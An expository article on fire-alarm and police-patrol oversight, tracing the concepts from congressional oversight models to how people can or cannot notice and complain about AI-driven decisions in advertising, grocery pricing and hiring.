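# Fire-alarm and police-patrol oversight of decisions made by AI

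## What police patrols and fire alarms are

Fire-alarm oversight and police-patrol oversight are two ways of controlling people who make decisions on someone else's behalf. The terms come from the study of the United States Congress, which passes laws, leaves federal agencies to carry them out, and then has to find out what the agencies do. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* defines that work, in words taken from a 1993 congressional committee, as "review, monitoring, and supervision" of the executive and of the way it puts policy into practice. An overseer (the legislature, regulator, court or other body whose job is to control the decision-maker) can look for problems itself, as a police officer does on patrol, or rely on people closer to the problems to raise the alarm.

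The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz introduced the distinction in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). They argued that Congress did oversee the agencies, but rationally preferred fire alarms to police patrols. Many scholars of the day had looked only for police patrols, found few, and concluded that Congress neglected oversight. McCubbins and Schwartz accepted none of the three explanations these scholars gave for the neglect: that public policy had become too complex for legislators to follow, that legislators left the agencies alone for the sake of good government, or that Congress had split its authority among so many committees that none was strong enough to do the job.

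### The two forms

In police-patrol oversight, the overseer looks for problems on its own initiative by inspecting a sample of decisions or systems. Congress does this by reading agency documents, commissioning studies, sending people to observe in the field and holding hearings to question officials. *And Congress Shall Know the Truth* (Grossman and Simon 2008) quotes the 1984 article's description of the purpose as "detecting and remedying any violations of legislative goals" and also discouraging them, since an agency that expects inspection has a reason to comply. The legal scholar Cuellar (2006) proposed an especially pure version, in which auditors would systematically sample officials' discretionary decisions, much as courts in some fraud cases judge a sample of the claims. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does much of this patrolling for Congress by auditing federal programs.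 In March 2013, the GAO reported that the average time to complete a veteran's benefits claim had risen from 161 days in fiscal year 2009 to 260 days in fiscal year 2012 (Kamarck 2016).

In fire-alarm oversight, the overseer relies on affected people, groups or other informed parties to report problems, and responds when they do. Most of the overseer's work comes before any report. Congress, for example, sets up complaint procedures, gives citizens rights to information, lets interest groups take part in agencies' proceedings and lets people challenge decisions in court. It then steps in when a complaint seems to deserve it.

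Later writers use the terms more loosely. Kamarck uses "fire-alarm" for oversight that follows a serious failure in the executive branch, one that catches Congress by surprise and usually makes headlines. The alarm in this sense is a scandal, whereas McCubbins and Schwartz meant channels that are always open, including for complaints that would never make the news. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994), Lupia and McCubbins count any signal from an informed party as a fire alarm, even one from the bureaucrats under scrutiny. It is safer to treat signals from those bureaucrats separately, as self-reports, because an agency that describes its own failures has more to lose from candor than an outsider has.

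### Why legislators prefer alarms

The 1984 argument starts from the premise that members of Congress want credit from potential voters and supporters. Patrols bring them little, because inspectors spend much of their time on decisions that harmed nobody, and voters don't give a legislator much credit for establishing that an agency did its job. Kamarck cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina, who also describes the time and effort spent on oversight as politically unrewarding.

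A patrol also misses things because it can only cover a sample. Kamarck counts about 7,200 staff in the personal offices of senators and representatives, compared with some 2.7 million civilians and nearly 1.5 million military personnel in the executive branch. More than half of the congressional staff work in the members' home districts, where they spend much of their time on fire-alarm work, fixing constituents' individual problems.

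Alarms also shift much of the work and expense of oversight away from the legislature. The person with the grievance gathers the evidence and perhaps pays a lawyer, and agencies and courts deal with many complaints before any legislator hears of them. Lupia and McCubbins add that direct monitoring undoes part of the reason for delegating, since a legislature that checks everything its specialists do saves no labor. They also acknowledge that an informant may have interests of his own and may mislead the legislature, a problem covered in detail in formal models of oversight.

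When a complaint leads to a remedy, someone is grateful for it. Complaints can also help Congress when it has written a statute with vague goals, as it often does. An inspector might be unable to tell whether an agency's decision violated such a statute, but a citizen who says that the decision hurt them, and that the law was meant to prevent this, gives legislators a concrete case on which to make up their minds.

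The strength of this argument depends on how many people complain. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 1,000 of them wrong. Inspectors who review a random 500 decisions will come across about five of the wrong ones. If one wronged person in twenty complains, the overseer hears of fifty with almost no effort. However many errors the agency makes, alarms turn up more of them than patrols do whenever the complaint rate (the share of wrongful decisions that lead to a complaint reaching an overseer) is higher than the share of all decisions that inspectors sample. In this example, the complaint rate is 5 percent and inspectors sample 0.5 percent of decisions.

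If the complaint rate falls to one in a thousand, the overseer hears of only one case and cannot tell whether the agency has improved or its victims have stopped noticing errors. The five errors the inspectors found in 500 decisions would still suggest that the agency gets about one decision in a hundred wrong, provided the inspectors can recognize errors.

### Serving legislators and serving the public

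The 1984 argument explains why sensible legislators who want to keep their seats would choose fire alarms over police patrols. It considers only what is good for legislators, which differs from what the public needs when harm goes unnoticed. A person who does not know that an agency has wronged her won't write to her legislator or change her vote. Her loss doesn't threaten his seat, so an alarm system that misses it still works well for him.

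Even when someone raises the alarm that an agency has drifted from what Congress wanted, members may have higher priorities. Terry Moe, another political scientist, argued against the view that Congress dominates the agencies. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of anonymous student notes, summarizes his objection: rational members worry about oversight only where they have an electoral incentive to do so.

Hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies has long been able to see enough of their work to complain about it. Grossman and Simon studied congressional oversight of these agencies, partly by interviewing former committee chairs, and found that it was largely reactive and driven by press reports of failures. But most of the outsiders that such oversight depends on were missing. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, contrasted intelligence with Walter Reed, a military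 hospital where Washington Post reporters raised the alarm about problems. He called intelligence "a black box" that lacked the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of government. Congress's public scrutiny of the National Security Agency's warrantless monitoring of international calls and emails followed a leak to The New York Times. The agency had kept the program secret, so ordinary callers could hardly have complained about it.

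Grossman and Simon were law students arguing for a reform in a short essay, and their handful of interviews cannot establish how often alarms fail. Their account of incentives is more convincing. A member gets public credit for correcting a failure after it makes headlines, but not for averting a threat in secret. Members therefore have reason to wait for an alarm even in a field where, as Grossman and Simon point out, hardly anyone is in a position to raise one.

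### What Congress does in practice

If McCubbins and Schwartz were right, Congress should respond often to alarms and patrol little. This has been hard to test. Joel Aberbach, whose 1990 book is the standard early study, counted hearings. Kamarck, drawing on his data, reports 782 oversight hearings outside the appropriations committees in the first half of 1983 and only 287 in the same months of 1997. Aberbach gave a more positive account at a panel described in the Wilson Center's *Overseeing Oversight*. He said that committees were meeting less but devoted almost a third of their meetings to oversight, a larger share than in earlier decades, and that the work brought members adequate political rewards. That last finding seems to conflict with the idea that looking for trouble never benefits members. The practitioners on the panel did not recognize Aberbach's description and thought that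 Congress oversaw the executive rather badly.

Part of the trouble is that counting hearings is an imprecise way to measure oversight. Steven Balla and Christopher Deering (2013) also used hearings, as most researchers on the subject do. But a committee can call a hearing because it wants to check on a program or because a scandal forces it to act, and a count doesn't distinguish between the two. It also leaves out any oversight that committees do without a hearing.

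In *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023), Selin and Moore looked beyond hearings and counted three kinds of oversight activity from 1999 to 2021. They studied the two committees with the broadest oversight powers, House Oversight and Reform and Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. The GAO gave them a list of the 6,248 documents it had sent to the committees. They searched websites and archives and found 744 investigative reports by the committees and their members, ranging from one page to 3,592. They also counted 3,061 hearings that were not mainly about a bill. Only 309 of the reports, about 42 percent, had any connection to a hearing, so counting hearings alone misses most of the written investigations. Selin and Moore also found little relation between divided government and the amount of oversight in any of the three forms, contrary to the common view that committees investigate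 mainly when the other party holds the White House.

Two of their cases show how poorly a count of hearings separates fire alarms from patrols. In July 2019 the news outlet ProPublica exposed a secret Facebook group in which Border Patrol agents joked about migrants' deaths. The House committee responded to this fire alarm by investigating for more than two years and publishing a staff report, but the count leaves the case out because the committee held no hearing on the group. In 2011 a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on whether food-service contractors were overcharging the government. Its chair, Claire McCaskill, admitted that the room was far from full. The count includes this hearing, although it looks much more like a patrol than a fire alarm.

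Selin and Moore classify what the committees did but don't establish what prompted it. A GAO evaluation may begin with a committee's curiosity or a constituent's complaint. The two committees they studied are also by far the most active in this work, so we can infer little from the totals about the rest of Congress. Still, six thousand audit documents are hard to explain if Congress only waits for complaints. Patrolling may have declined over time. The GAO sent the House committee's chair an average of 271 documents a year around the turn of the century and 87 a year in the Congress of 2019 to 2021. Selin and Moore suggest that legislators may instead have found other sources of information.

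Scholars differ on whether oversight changes what agencies do. Feinstein, in *Congress in the Administrative State*, argues that it significantly affects how agencies behave and that scholars have too often overlooked it. Selin and Moore, reviewing other work, saw little evidence that congressional review makes agencies more responsive.

### From Congress to companies and AI systems

The distinction also applies to regulators that oversee companies. In the United States, a worker who suspects discrimination can file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which is a fire alarm. A commissioner can also bring a charge without a worker's complaint, which is closer to a patrol. Courts rely almost entirely on alarms because judges cannot go out and find cases. A regulator's staff do not stand for election, so the part of the 1984 argument about votes applies to them weakly if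 at all, but the part about cost applies in full. One large difference is that many of the alarms Congress created for the public, such as requests for government records and the right to comment on a proposed rule, apply to agencies, and private companies have no general duty to offer anything similar.

When a decision involves AI, the decision-maker is the agency or company that uses the system and answers for its decisions. (The phrase "fire alarm for AGI", familiar from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, has an unrelated meaning. It refers to an event that would convince people that AI with human-level general abilities is near.) AI can enter a decision in three ways, which differ greatly in what the affected person can notice.

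An AI system may make a decision alone, as when a lender's model rejects an online credit card application and no employee ever opens the file. The applicant knows about the rejection but may not know that a machine made it.

An AI system may recommend a decision and leave a human to make it. For example, a health insurer's model predicts how many days of nursing care a patient will need, and an employee who sees the prediction decides when payment stops. The patient deals with a person and may never learn about the prediction or how closely the employee followed it.

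A system may also affect people by scoring, ranking or targeting them. For example, an advertising system predicts who is likely to click on a job advertisement and shows it to those people. Everyone else may suffer an unseen loss, which is a harm that consists in something not happening. In this case, they don't find out about the job, so nobody has to refuse them.

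## When an overseer can learn from a complaint

Bawn (1994) points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that fire alarms are by definition groups with a stake in the agency's decisions, so their reports are not necessarily credible. The overseer also tends to know less about the matter than the agency or the person complaining. Lupia and McCubbins built a formal model to work out when she can still learn from a complaint.

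### The model

The model is a game with two players, an overseer and an alarm-raiser. Policies lie on a line from 0 to 1, which could represent how strictly an agency checks benefit claims. The agency has proposed a new policy, o, to replace the status quo, sq. Each player has an ideal point on the line and prefers whichever of the two policies is closer to it. The overseer knows where the status quo lies but not where the proposal lies. The alarm-raiser knows both, and also knows his own ideal point, which the overseer may only be able to guess.

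The alarm-raiser moves first by telling the overseer that the proposal is "better" or "worse" for her than the status quo, and he may be lying. Then, with probability v, a verifier shows her the proposal's true position. The alarm-raiser incurs a penalty t only if the verifier exposes a lie. The overseer can next incur a monitoring cost to find out the position for herself, which is the model's form of police patrol. Finally, she accepts the proposal or keeps the status quo.

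The verifier stands for anyone who might check the alarm-raiser's claim, such as a rival group or an auditor. The penalty might be a fine or the loss of reputation.

Suppose that the overseer's ideal point is 0.3, the status quo is 0.6 and the alarm-raiser's ideal point is 0.9. The overseer gains from proposals between 0 and 0.6, and the alarm-raiser gains from proposals above 0.6, so she and he never want the same outcome. Let the penalty for lying be 0.2, in the same units as distances on the line, and the probability of verification be 0.5. For simplicity, suppose also that she believes an unverified "better" and does no monitoring. She might well do so if she did not know his ideal point and thought that he probably shared her view.

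If the proposal lies above 0.6, the honest message is "worse", and the policy stays at 0.6. If the alarm-raiser falsely says "better", he gets the new policy half the time. The other half, the verifier exposes him, he incurs a penalty of 0.2, and the status quo remains. His expected penalty is therefore 0.1, so he benefits from lying only if half of his gain from the new policy exceeds 0.1.

- At o = 0.7, the policy would move 0.1 closer to his ideal. Half of that is 0.05, so he tells the truth.
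- At o = 0.8, half the gain is exactly 0.1 and he has nothing to win by lying.
- At o = 0.9, half the gain is 0.15, so he lies.
- Above 0.9, the policy overshoots his ideal and the gain shrinks, until at 1.0 he only breaks even again.

So a false "better" benefits the alarm-raiser only if the proposal lies between 0.8 and 1.0, and an overseer who hears "better" can rule out everything from 0.6 to 0.8. The message may still be false, but then the proposal must be far from what she wants. She doesn't need to know the alarm-raiser's ideal point to work this out, because moving a policy by 0.2 or less can't be worth more than 0.2 to anyone. Lupia and McCubbins use a more cautious test in their own proof. They compare the penalty with the whole gain and ignore the chance that verification defeats the lie, so their test would rule out only 0.6 to 0.7.

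Small changes in the probability of verification matter a lot here. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.6, lying is not worthwhile anywhere on the line. If it falls to 0.1, the overseer can use the message to rule out only the range from 0.6 to about 0.62, and so learns almost nothing.

### Four conditions for learning

The worked case relies on two of the four conditions that Lupia and McCubbins identify, a penalty for lying and some chance of verification. *Who Controls?* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994), a companion article, explains the effect of a penalty in dollars. If a lie costs $10, a listener can conclude that the statement is true or that the lie is worth more than $10 to the speaker. The penalty has an effect only if there is some chance that the liar will be caught and then punished, and catching him is usually harder than punishing him.

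Another condition is that the overseer can see that an informed person has spent money or effort. If an agency spends $100 to propose a change, the change must be worth at least $100 to the agency, so the overseer can rule out trivial changes. The remaining condition is that the alarm-raiser wants much the same outcome as the overseer. If the overseer is sure of this, she can treat whatever he says as true.

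Except in a few extreme cases, no single condition is necessary or sufficient. But if all four are absent, the overseer can learn nothing from the alarm-raiser, and if monitoring also takes too many resources, delegation becomes abdication. She can still formally reject proposals but can't tell which ones to reject. If the agency happens to share her aims, she may like the result without having done anything to bring it about.

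Lupia and McCubbins give a numerical example in which policies lie on a line from 0 to 1. The overseer's ideal point is 0.5, the status quo is 0.2, and the agency proposes its own ideal, 0.1. The overseer thinks the proposal is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, so on average she expects it to be 0.25 away from her ideal. The status quo is 0.3 away, so she accepts the proposal and ends up with a policy 0.4 away. Adding an alarm-raiser doesn't help if he secretly wants 0.1 too and she thinks there is an 80 percent chance that he shares her ideal. He says the proposal is better than the status quo, and she makes the same mistake. An expected penalty of 0.1 for lying changes the result, because it cancels everything he would gain by moving the policy from 0.2 to 0.1. He then says the proposal is worse, and she keeps the status quo.

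Lupia and McCubbins draw the optimistic lesson that legislators can create the conditions they need to learn from a complaint, for example by setting up an auditor such as the GAO or by encouraging rival groups to check one another's claims. A lobbyist whose access depends on his reputation has reason to be accurate, because a legislator he has misled may not listen to him again.

Bawn accepts the model but doubts one of its illustrative cases, in which the informants' views lie between those of Congress and the agency. In regulation, she argues, the informants are usually the winners and losers from a decision, and they hold more extreme views than either. Legislators answer to mixed constituencies and must compromise. They know what the Sierra Club and the National Coal Association want from air quality rules, but are less sure what the current rules achieve. If she is right, overseers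 can seldom count on informants to share their preferences, so they have a greater need for verification and penalties. A person who has lost a benefit or a job is also an interested party, and does not have a lobbyist's reputation to protect.

### Complaints come from one side

Complaints can mislead an overseer even if every one of them is true. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) models an official who decides whether to give a client something he wants, such as a benefit or a residence permit. The client knows whether he deserves it, and he complains if the official wrongly refuses but keeps quiet if she wrongly approves. The overseer therefore hears only about the wrongful refusals.

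The official knows this too, so she has a reason to give clients what they want. Suppose she judges 80 percent of cases correctly and the overseer investigates every complaint. If she refuses a claim she believes is undeserved, there is a 20 percent chance that she is wrong, in which case the client complains and the overseer discovers the mistake. If she approves the claim against her own judgment, there is an 80 percent chance that she is wrong, but nobody will complain, so the overseer will discover the mistake only if he happens to inspect that approval. The overseer must inspect at least a quarter of approvals to make honest refusal the safer course, since 80 percent of a quarter is 20 percent.

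The overseer could also make refusals less dangerous by ignoring some complaints. If she investigated only half of them, inspecting one approval in eight would be enough. Prendergast shows that when officials are tempted to give in, an overseer who wants them to work hard will leave some valid complaints unanswered and inspect approvals more often than the errors in them would justify. If the cost of inspection rises with the square of its frequency, she ends up inspecting more than she otherwise would and correcting fewer mistakes. Unresponsive bureaucracies may therefore be more sensible than their clients suppose, but the argument is a proof from assumptions. Prendergast's evidence that officials do give in is mostly press reports, such as one about American tax auditors who became timid after Congress tightened its oversight of them.

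Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, similarly argues that even public-spirited regulators may decide cases in whatever way keeps interest groups quiet and mistakes out of public view.

The people who choose an AI model's cut-off score may fear complaints, even though the model does not. If a benefits agency loosened its fraud-detection model until the complaints stopped, it would probably pay many claims it should refuse. An agency or company can also avoid complaints by making its errors harder to see. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, study a related problem among elected officials. In one version of their model, an official chooses between acting and leaving things alone, while a rival looks for proof of her mistakes to show voters. If mistaken actions leave more evidence than mistaken inaction, an official who is unsure of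 herself may do nothing, even when her information favors acting. For an official whose information is right 60 percent of the time, this happens when the rival is more than one and a half times as likely to find proof of a mistaken action as of mistaken inaction.

A lender could follow the same logic. Rejected applicants can complain, but people who never saw the offer don't know there was anything to apply for. If the lender's advertising system shows the offer only to people its credit model would accept, there will be fewer rejections and complaints, but the people it excludes will be no better off.

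In *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (1996), Hugo Hopenhayn and Susanne Lohmann analyze an overseer who relies on signals from the media, interest groups and constituents, and show how an uneven flow of outside information leads to uneven political control. Their later paper, *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* (Lohmann and Hopenhayn, 1998), argues that regulators' decisions become biased and inconsistent when the overseer's tools are simple and her information is crude compared with the problems the regulators face. In drug approval, for example, patients injured by an approved drug can raise an alarm, but a patient who would have recovered with a drug still awaiting approval rarely knows it. An overseer who responded only to alarms would push the regulator toward excessive caution.

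### Crying wolf

An overseer can also hear too many alarms, including true ones. Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec studied this with a model of American courts in *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*. A lower court decides a case, and a higher court sees the ruling but not the facts behind it. Someone who knows the facts, such as a dissenting judge or an interest group, can alert the higher court, though doing so carries some burden. The higher court then decides whether reviewing the case is worth the time.

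Reviewing a case reveals its facts, so nobody in this model gains by raising a false alarm. But the higher court has to guess from the alarm how serious the error is. An alarm is a good reason to review the case if the alarm-raiser reports only grave errors. If he also reports trivial ones, the typical alarm concerns a less serious error, and the higher court reviews fewer of the cases he reports. The lower court then has less to fear and may follow the higher court's wishes less often than if he complained less. Beim and colleagues find that compliance is highest when alarms are neither very rare nor very frequent.

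Shared preferences solved the problem of lying in the earlier model, but an alarm-raiser who shares the higher court's preferences exactly and bears comparable costs still complains too often. He considers whether the case at hand is worth correcting, but not that his readiness to complain makes all his alarms less persuasive.

Making it harder to complain would reduce the number of complaints and might make the remaining ones more informative. Prendergast's argument requires a small burden on complaining, because without one every refused client would complain and the overseer would learn nothing. If the burden is very large, nobody complains. The right level depends on what the person stands to gain. A fee or a long form that barely troubles a company fighting over a license could deter someone who has lost a week's benefits.

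### From noticing a decision to getting a response

All these models assume that somebody is well informed. Lupia and McCubbins's alarm-raiser knows exactly what the agency has proposed, Prendergast's client knows what he deserves, and the dissenting judge has read the case. Two models are partial exceptions. In a version that Bawn describes, an unorganized group has to spend effort to find out what a proposal would do, though it already knows that the proposal exists. In Cameron and Gordon's model, the informant obtains evidence only some of the time.

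AI puts this assumption in doubt. People who don't notice a loss have no reason to complain about it, and a patient who learns that her nursing care ended because of a prediction may have no way to judge whether the prediction was sound. If people can't tell a wrongful refusal from a justified one, even a large number of complaints is much less useful to an overseer. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly. If claimants complain without knowing which kind of refusal they received, about one complaint in ten will be justified. That is the same proportion as among all refusals, so the overseer could do equally well by picking refusals at random.

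For a complaint to lead to a correction, several things must happen in order:

1. The person notices that someone, or some system, has made a decision about them.
2. They can tell that the decision was wrong.
3. They complain.
4. The overseer receives the complaint.
5. The overseer believes it.
6. The overseer acts on it.

The four conditions of Lupia and McCubbins are mainly about whether the overseer believes what she hears. A bigger penalty for lying or a more reliable verifier doesn't help a person who never noticed the decision. An overseer who believes a complaint may still not respond to it. In *Fire Alarms and the Congressional Control of the Bureaucracy*, Bellodi used data on 13 million public comments about proposed rules and found that members of Congress respond to alarms selectively.

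The complaint rate is the share of wronged people who notice the decision, multiplied by the share of those who can tell it was wrong, the share of those who then complain, and the share of those complaints that reach the overseer. Suppose half of wronged people notice the decision, a fifth of those can tell it was wrong, a tenth of those complain, and half of the complaints arrive. The complaint rate is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent. The overseer hears of only one wrongful decision in 200, even though none of the four shares is below 10 percent.

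Because the shares multiply, one very low share keeps the complaint rate low. If the decision moves to a system that few people can see, and only 5 percent notice it, the complaint rate falls to 0.05 percent. Free legal help that doubled the number of complaints would raise the rate to only 0.1 percent. If nobody notices, legal help has no effect on the rate.

### What silence means

In Lupia and McCubbins's game, the alarm-raiser always says "better" or "worse". Real overseers mostly hear nothing and have to decide what the silence means.

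Silence is good news if it comes from someone who would certainly have known about a problem and wanted to report it. Cameron and Gordon give the example of a civil engineers' association that always favors more spending on roads and bridges. If even the engineers don't complain about the bridges, the bridges are probably sound. In general, though, an overseer who hears nothing can't tell whether the informant found no problem or chose not to report one. The informant may have kept quiet because he already had what he wanted. Epstein and O'Halloran (1995), in *A Theory of Strategic Oversight*, show that the threat of an alarm can be enough to win an interest group concessions from an agency. The group's silence then shows that the agency has satisfied the group, but not how it has treated everyone else.

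People affected by AI-driven decisions may be silent simply because they don't know what happened. How much their silence should reassure an overseer depends on the complaint rate. Suppose a system has made 10,000 decisions, and the overseer thinks it equally likely to be good, with 1 percent of its decisions wrong, or bad, with 10 percent wrong. A good system would have made 100 wrong decisions, and a bad one 1,000. Suppose also that only wronged people complain, and do so independently of one another.

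If the complaint rate is 1 percent, the overseer should expect one complaint about the good system and ten about the bad one. Under the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, the probability of no complaints when m are expected is e⁻ᵐ, which is 0.368 for the good system and about 0.00005 for the bad one. Since the two systems were equally likely at the start, the probability that a system that draws no complaints is good is 0.368 divided by the sum of the two figures, or more than 99.9 percent.

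At a complaint rate of 0.1 percent, the expected numbers of complaints fall to 0.1 and 1, and the probabilities of receiving none rise to 0.905 and 0.368. If the overseer receives no complaints, she can be only about 71 percent confident that the system is good, and there is a 29 percent chance that it has wronged 1,000 people.

| Complaint rate | Expected complaints, good system | Expected complaints, bad system | Chance of silence, good system | Chance of silence, bad system | Chance that a silent system is good |
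|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 0.368 | 0.00005 | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.368 | 71% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.905 | 52% |

Assuming that complaints are independent makes the alarm system look better than it is. Complaints often come in clusters, because a lawyer or reporter who finds one victim looks for others. If all the complaints depend on someone finding that first victim, the chance that the bad system produces no complaints is higher than the table shows.

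A larger number of decisions can make up for a low complaint rate. At a rate of 0.1 percent, silence after 100,000 decisions is as reassuring as silence after 10,000 at 1 percent. AI systems often make that many decisions, but the overseer has to know the complaint rate to judge how reassuring the silence is, and she can't work out the rate from complaints alone. A good system with a complaint rate of 1 percent and a bad system with a rate of 0.1 percent both produce an average of one complaint per 10,000 decisions.

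Suppose the overseer thinks it equally likely that the complaint rate is 1 percent and that it is zero because nobody can see the decisions. After 10,000 decisions without a complaint, the probability that the system is good rises from 50 percent to only 58 percent, while the probability that nobody can complain rises from 50 percent to 84 percent. After 100,000 decisions without a complaint, she can be nearly certain that nobody can complain, and the probability that the system is good has fallen back to 50 percent.

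## Whether people can tell that a decision was made about them

An overseer who hears no complaints needs to know whether the people affected could have noticed anything to complain about. Some do not know they have lost anything. Others know the outcome, such as a rejection, but not that software was behind it, because they heard from a human employee or received a standard letter. An agency may also announce its decision in a way that never reaches the person.

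### Job and housing advertisements

Whenever Facebook has room to show a user an ad, it runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The highest bid doesn't always win. According to *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025), Facebook multiplies each bid by the estimated chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as click, and adds a score for the ad's quality.

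Suppose a sawmill with a job to fill bids $10 per click, a cosmetics company bids $5, and their ads have the same quality score. Facebook's model estimates that a certain woman has a 1 percent chance of clicking on the job ad and a 4 percent chance of clicking on the cosmetics ad. The job ad is then worth 10 cents in the auction and the cosmetics ad 20 cents. She sees the cosmetics ad and never hears of the job, even though the sawmill was willing to reach her and bid twice as much.

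Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested what this process does to real job ads. They advertised eleven types of job, using five pictures for each, and ran all the ads for the same 24 hours with the same target audience and bidding strategy. The ads for lumber jobs reached an audience over 90 percent male and over 70 percent white, while the ads for janitors reached one over 65 percent female and over 75 percent Black. Audiences for housing ads also ranged from about 51 percent to over 72 percent Black. Other advertisers' demand for particular users can't explain the differences between the job ads, because all the job ads faced the same competition.

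To check whether users caused the skew by clicking on some ads and ignoring others, the researchers made the pictures 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Facebook still delivered the ads with stereotypically masculine pictures to more men than the ads with stereotypically feminine ones. Users couldn't have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so software had probably classified the pictures and steered the ads accordingly. Ali and colleagues say that their results describe their own ads and not job ads in general.

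A woman who wasn't shown the lumber ad has no reason to complain, because nothing happened to her. Even if she later learned that the audience was 90 percent male, she couldn't show that she had lost anything. Advertising budgets often cover only part of the target audience, so she might not have seen the ad under an even-handed system either. The skew is visible in the audience as a whole but not in any one person's case.

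The employer is not much better placed to raise the alarm. Ali and colleagues point out that Facebook may exclude people from an opportunity without the user or the advertiser knowing. Facebook didn't tell advertisers the racial breakdown of the people their ads reached, so the researchers had to work it out using public voter records.

In 2022 Meta, Facebook's parent company, settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing ads. It agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which compares the people who see an ad with the people eligible to see it and adjusts bids to narrow any gap. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men receive 40 percent of the views, the gap is 10 percent. Meta must keep the gap between men and women below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views. For race, which Meta estimates from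 surnames and zip codes, the target is 81 percent of those ads. Meta also chose to use the system for job and credit ads.

Imana and colleagues tested this remedy by running pairs of campaigns for the same ad, one with the system and one without. The system narrowed the gaps, but the ads it adjusted reached fewer people for the same money. The settlement allows this. Compliance is measured by views, so repeated views by the same few women can improve the figures without informing any more women about a job. Meta can also close a gap by showing an ad to fewer men. People who miss an ad because of the remedy are as unlikely to notice that they missed it as the people the remedy was meant to help.

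The 2025 experiments tested the remedy and did not repeat the 2019 study. But Imana and colleagues cite later audits that found skews in job and education advertising that may violate anti-discrimination law.

### Prices that only a comparison reveals

Shoppers can see the price of a box of eggs but not whether another shopper is paying less. In September 2025 the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the testing organization Consumer Reports and the journalism nonprofit More Perfect Union ran five tests of the grocery delivery platform Instacart. Volunteers simultaneously filled their online carts with the same 18 to 20 items from the same store and took screenshots of the prices (Groundwork Collaborative, *Same Cart Different Price*, 2025). Of 437 volunteers, 193 supplied data complete enough to analyze.

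About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and for those items the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest. At a Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. In Seattle, the same basket cost some shoppers $114.34 and others $123.93.

In 2022, Instacart bought Eversight, a company that uses AI to run pricing experiments. It told retailers on its website that "End shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment." The prices on the screen could mislead even an attentive shopper. In one test, everyone could buy a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59, so the discount looked bigger to some shoppers than to others.

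The tests did not show that Instacart charged people according to who they were. The company said that it assigned customers to price groups at random and used no personal data in these experiments. The investigators' analysis fits this, since age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart explained almost none of the price differences. The investigators multiplied a year's grocery spending by the average gap of about 7 percent between basket totals, and estimated that the practice could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. A household would lose that much only if it nearly always got the highest prices instead of the lowest, which is unlikely if Instacart keeps reassigning customers at random.

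The response was quick once the prices were public. Groundwork Collaborative's *Facing Backlash and FTC Probe, Instacart Ends Pricing Experiments* (2025) describes heavy media coverage, a letter from Capitol Hill and an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. On December 22, Instacart said it would end the program, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). Fire-alarm oversight worked well here, but it depended on hundreds of people agreeing to shop at the same moment, because a single customer would have seen one price and had nothing to compare it with.

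### Rejections with a hidden cause

Job applicants often hear that an employer has rejected them, but they may not hear what part software played. For *Understanding public perceptions towards automated decision-making in recruitment* (2025), the research agency Revealing Reality held focus groups with 33 recent job applicants on behalf of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. Most thought that automated decisions were common in recruitment, but none could recall seeing any information about them while applying. They looked for clues instead. One took a very fast rejection as a sign of automation, and another was suspicious of identical emails from different employers.

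The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately recruited some people with a low opinion of automation. In 2026 Greenhouse, a company that sells hiring software, surveyed 2,950 active job seekers and found a similar pattern. According to Recruiting Headlines' *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview*, 63 percent had been through an interview with an AI, and 70 percent of candidates said nobody had clearly told them about the AI upfront. Greenhouse has a commercial interest in the subject, so its figures are best treated as rough.

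People can know that they are talking to a machine without knowing what it is assessing. An applicant quoted in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of automated video interviews, had received an email about a "standard interview procedure" that gave setup tips but did not explain how the system worked or what it would assess. Other applicants wondered whether the software was scoring their eye contact or facial expressions. The problem may be worse for blind applicants. Participants in *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (2026) believed that software was rejecting them over the layout and formatting of their applications, but they could not fully check the formatting themselves or find out whether it was the reason.

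Even employers sometimes don't know when software is making a decision. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* used evidence gathered from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many were probably making decisions without meaningful human involvement, although some of them believed that their tools only supported a human decision. According to the ICO's *Key findings*, employers who did not think they were making automated decisions did not tell candidates about them or provide the safeguards that the law requires. The employers had volunteered to talk to the ICO, and those with more to hide may have chosen not to.

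The ICO also thought that candidates would know about the tools, because using them was an obvious part of applying. This is compatible with what the focus groups found, because a candidate can know about a tool without knowing what it decides. Someone who plays a computer game as part of a job application will almost certainly notice the software, but she may still assume that a recruiter will read her application whatever her score, when the score has already ruled her out.

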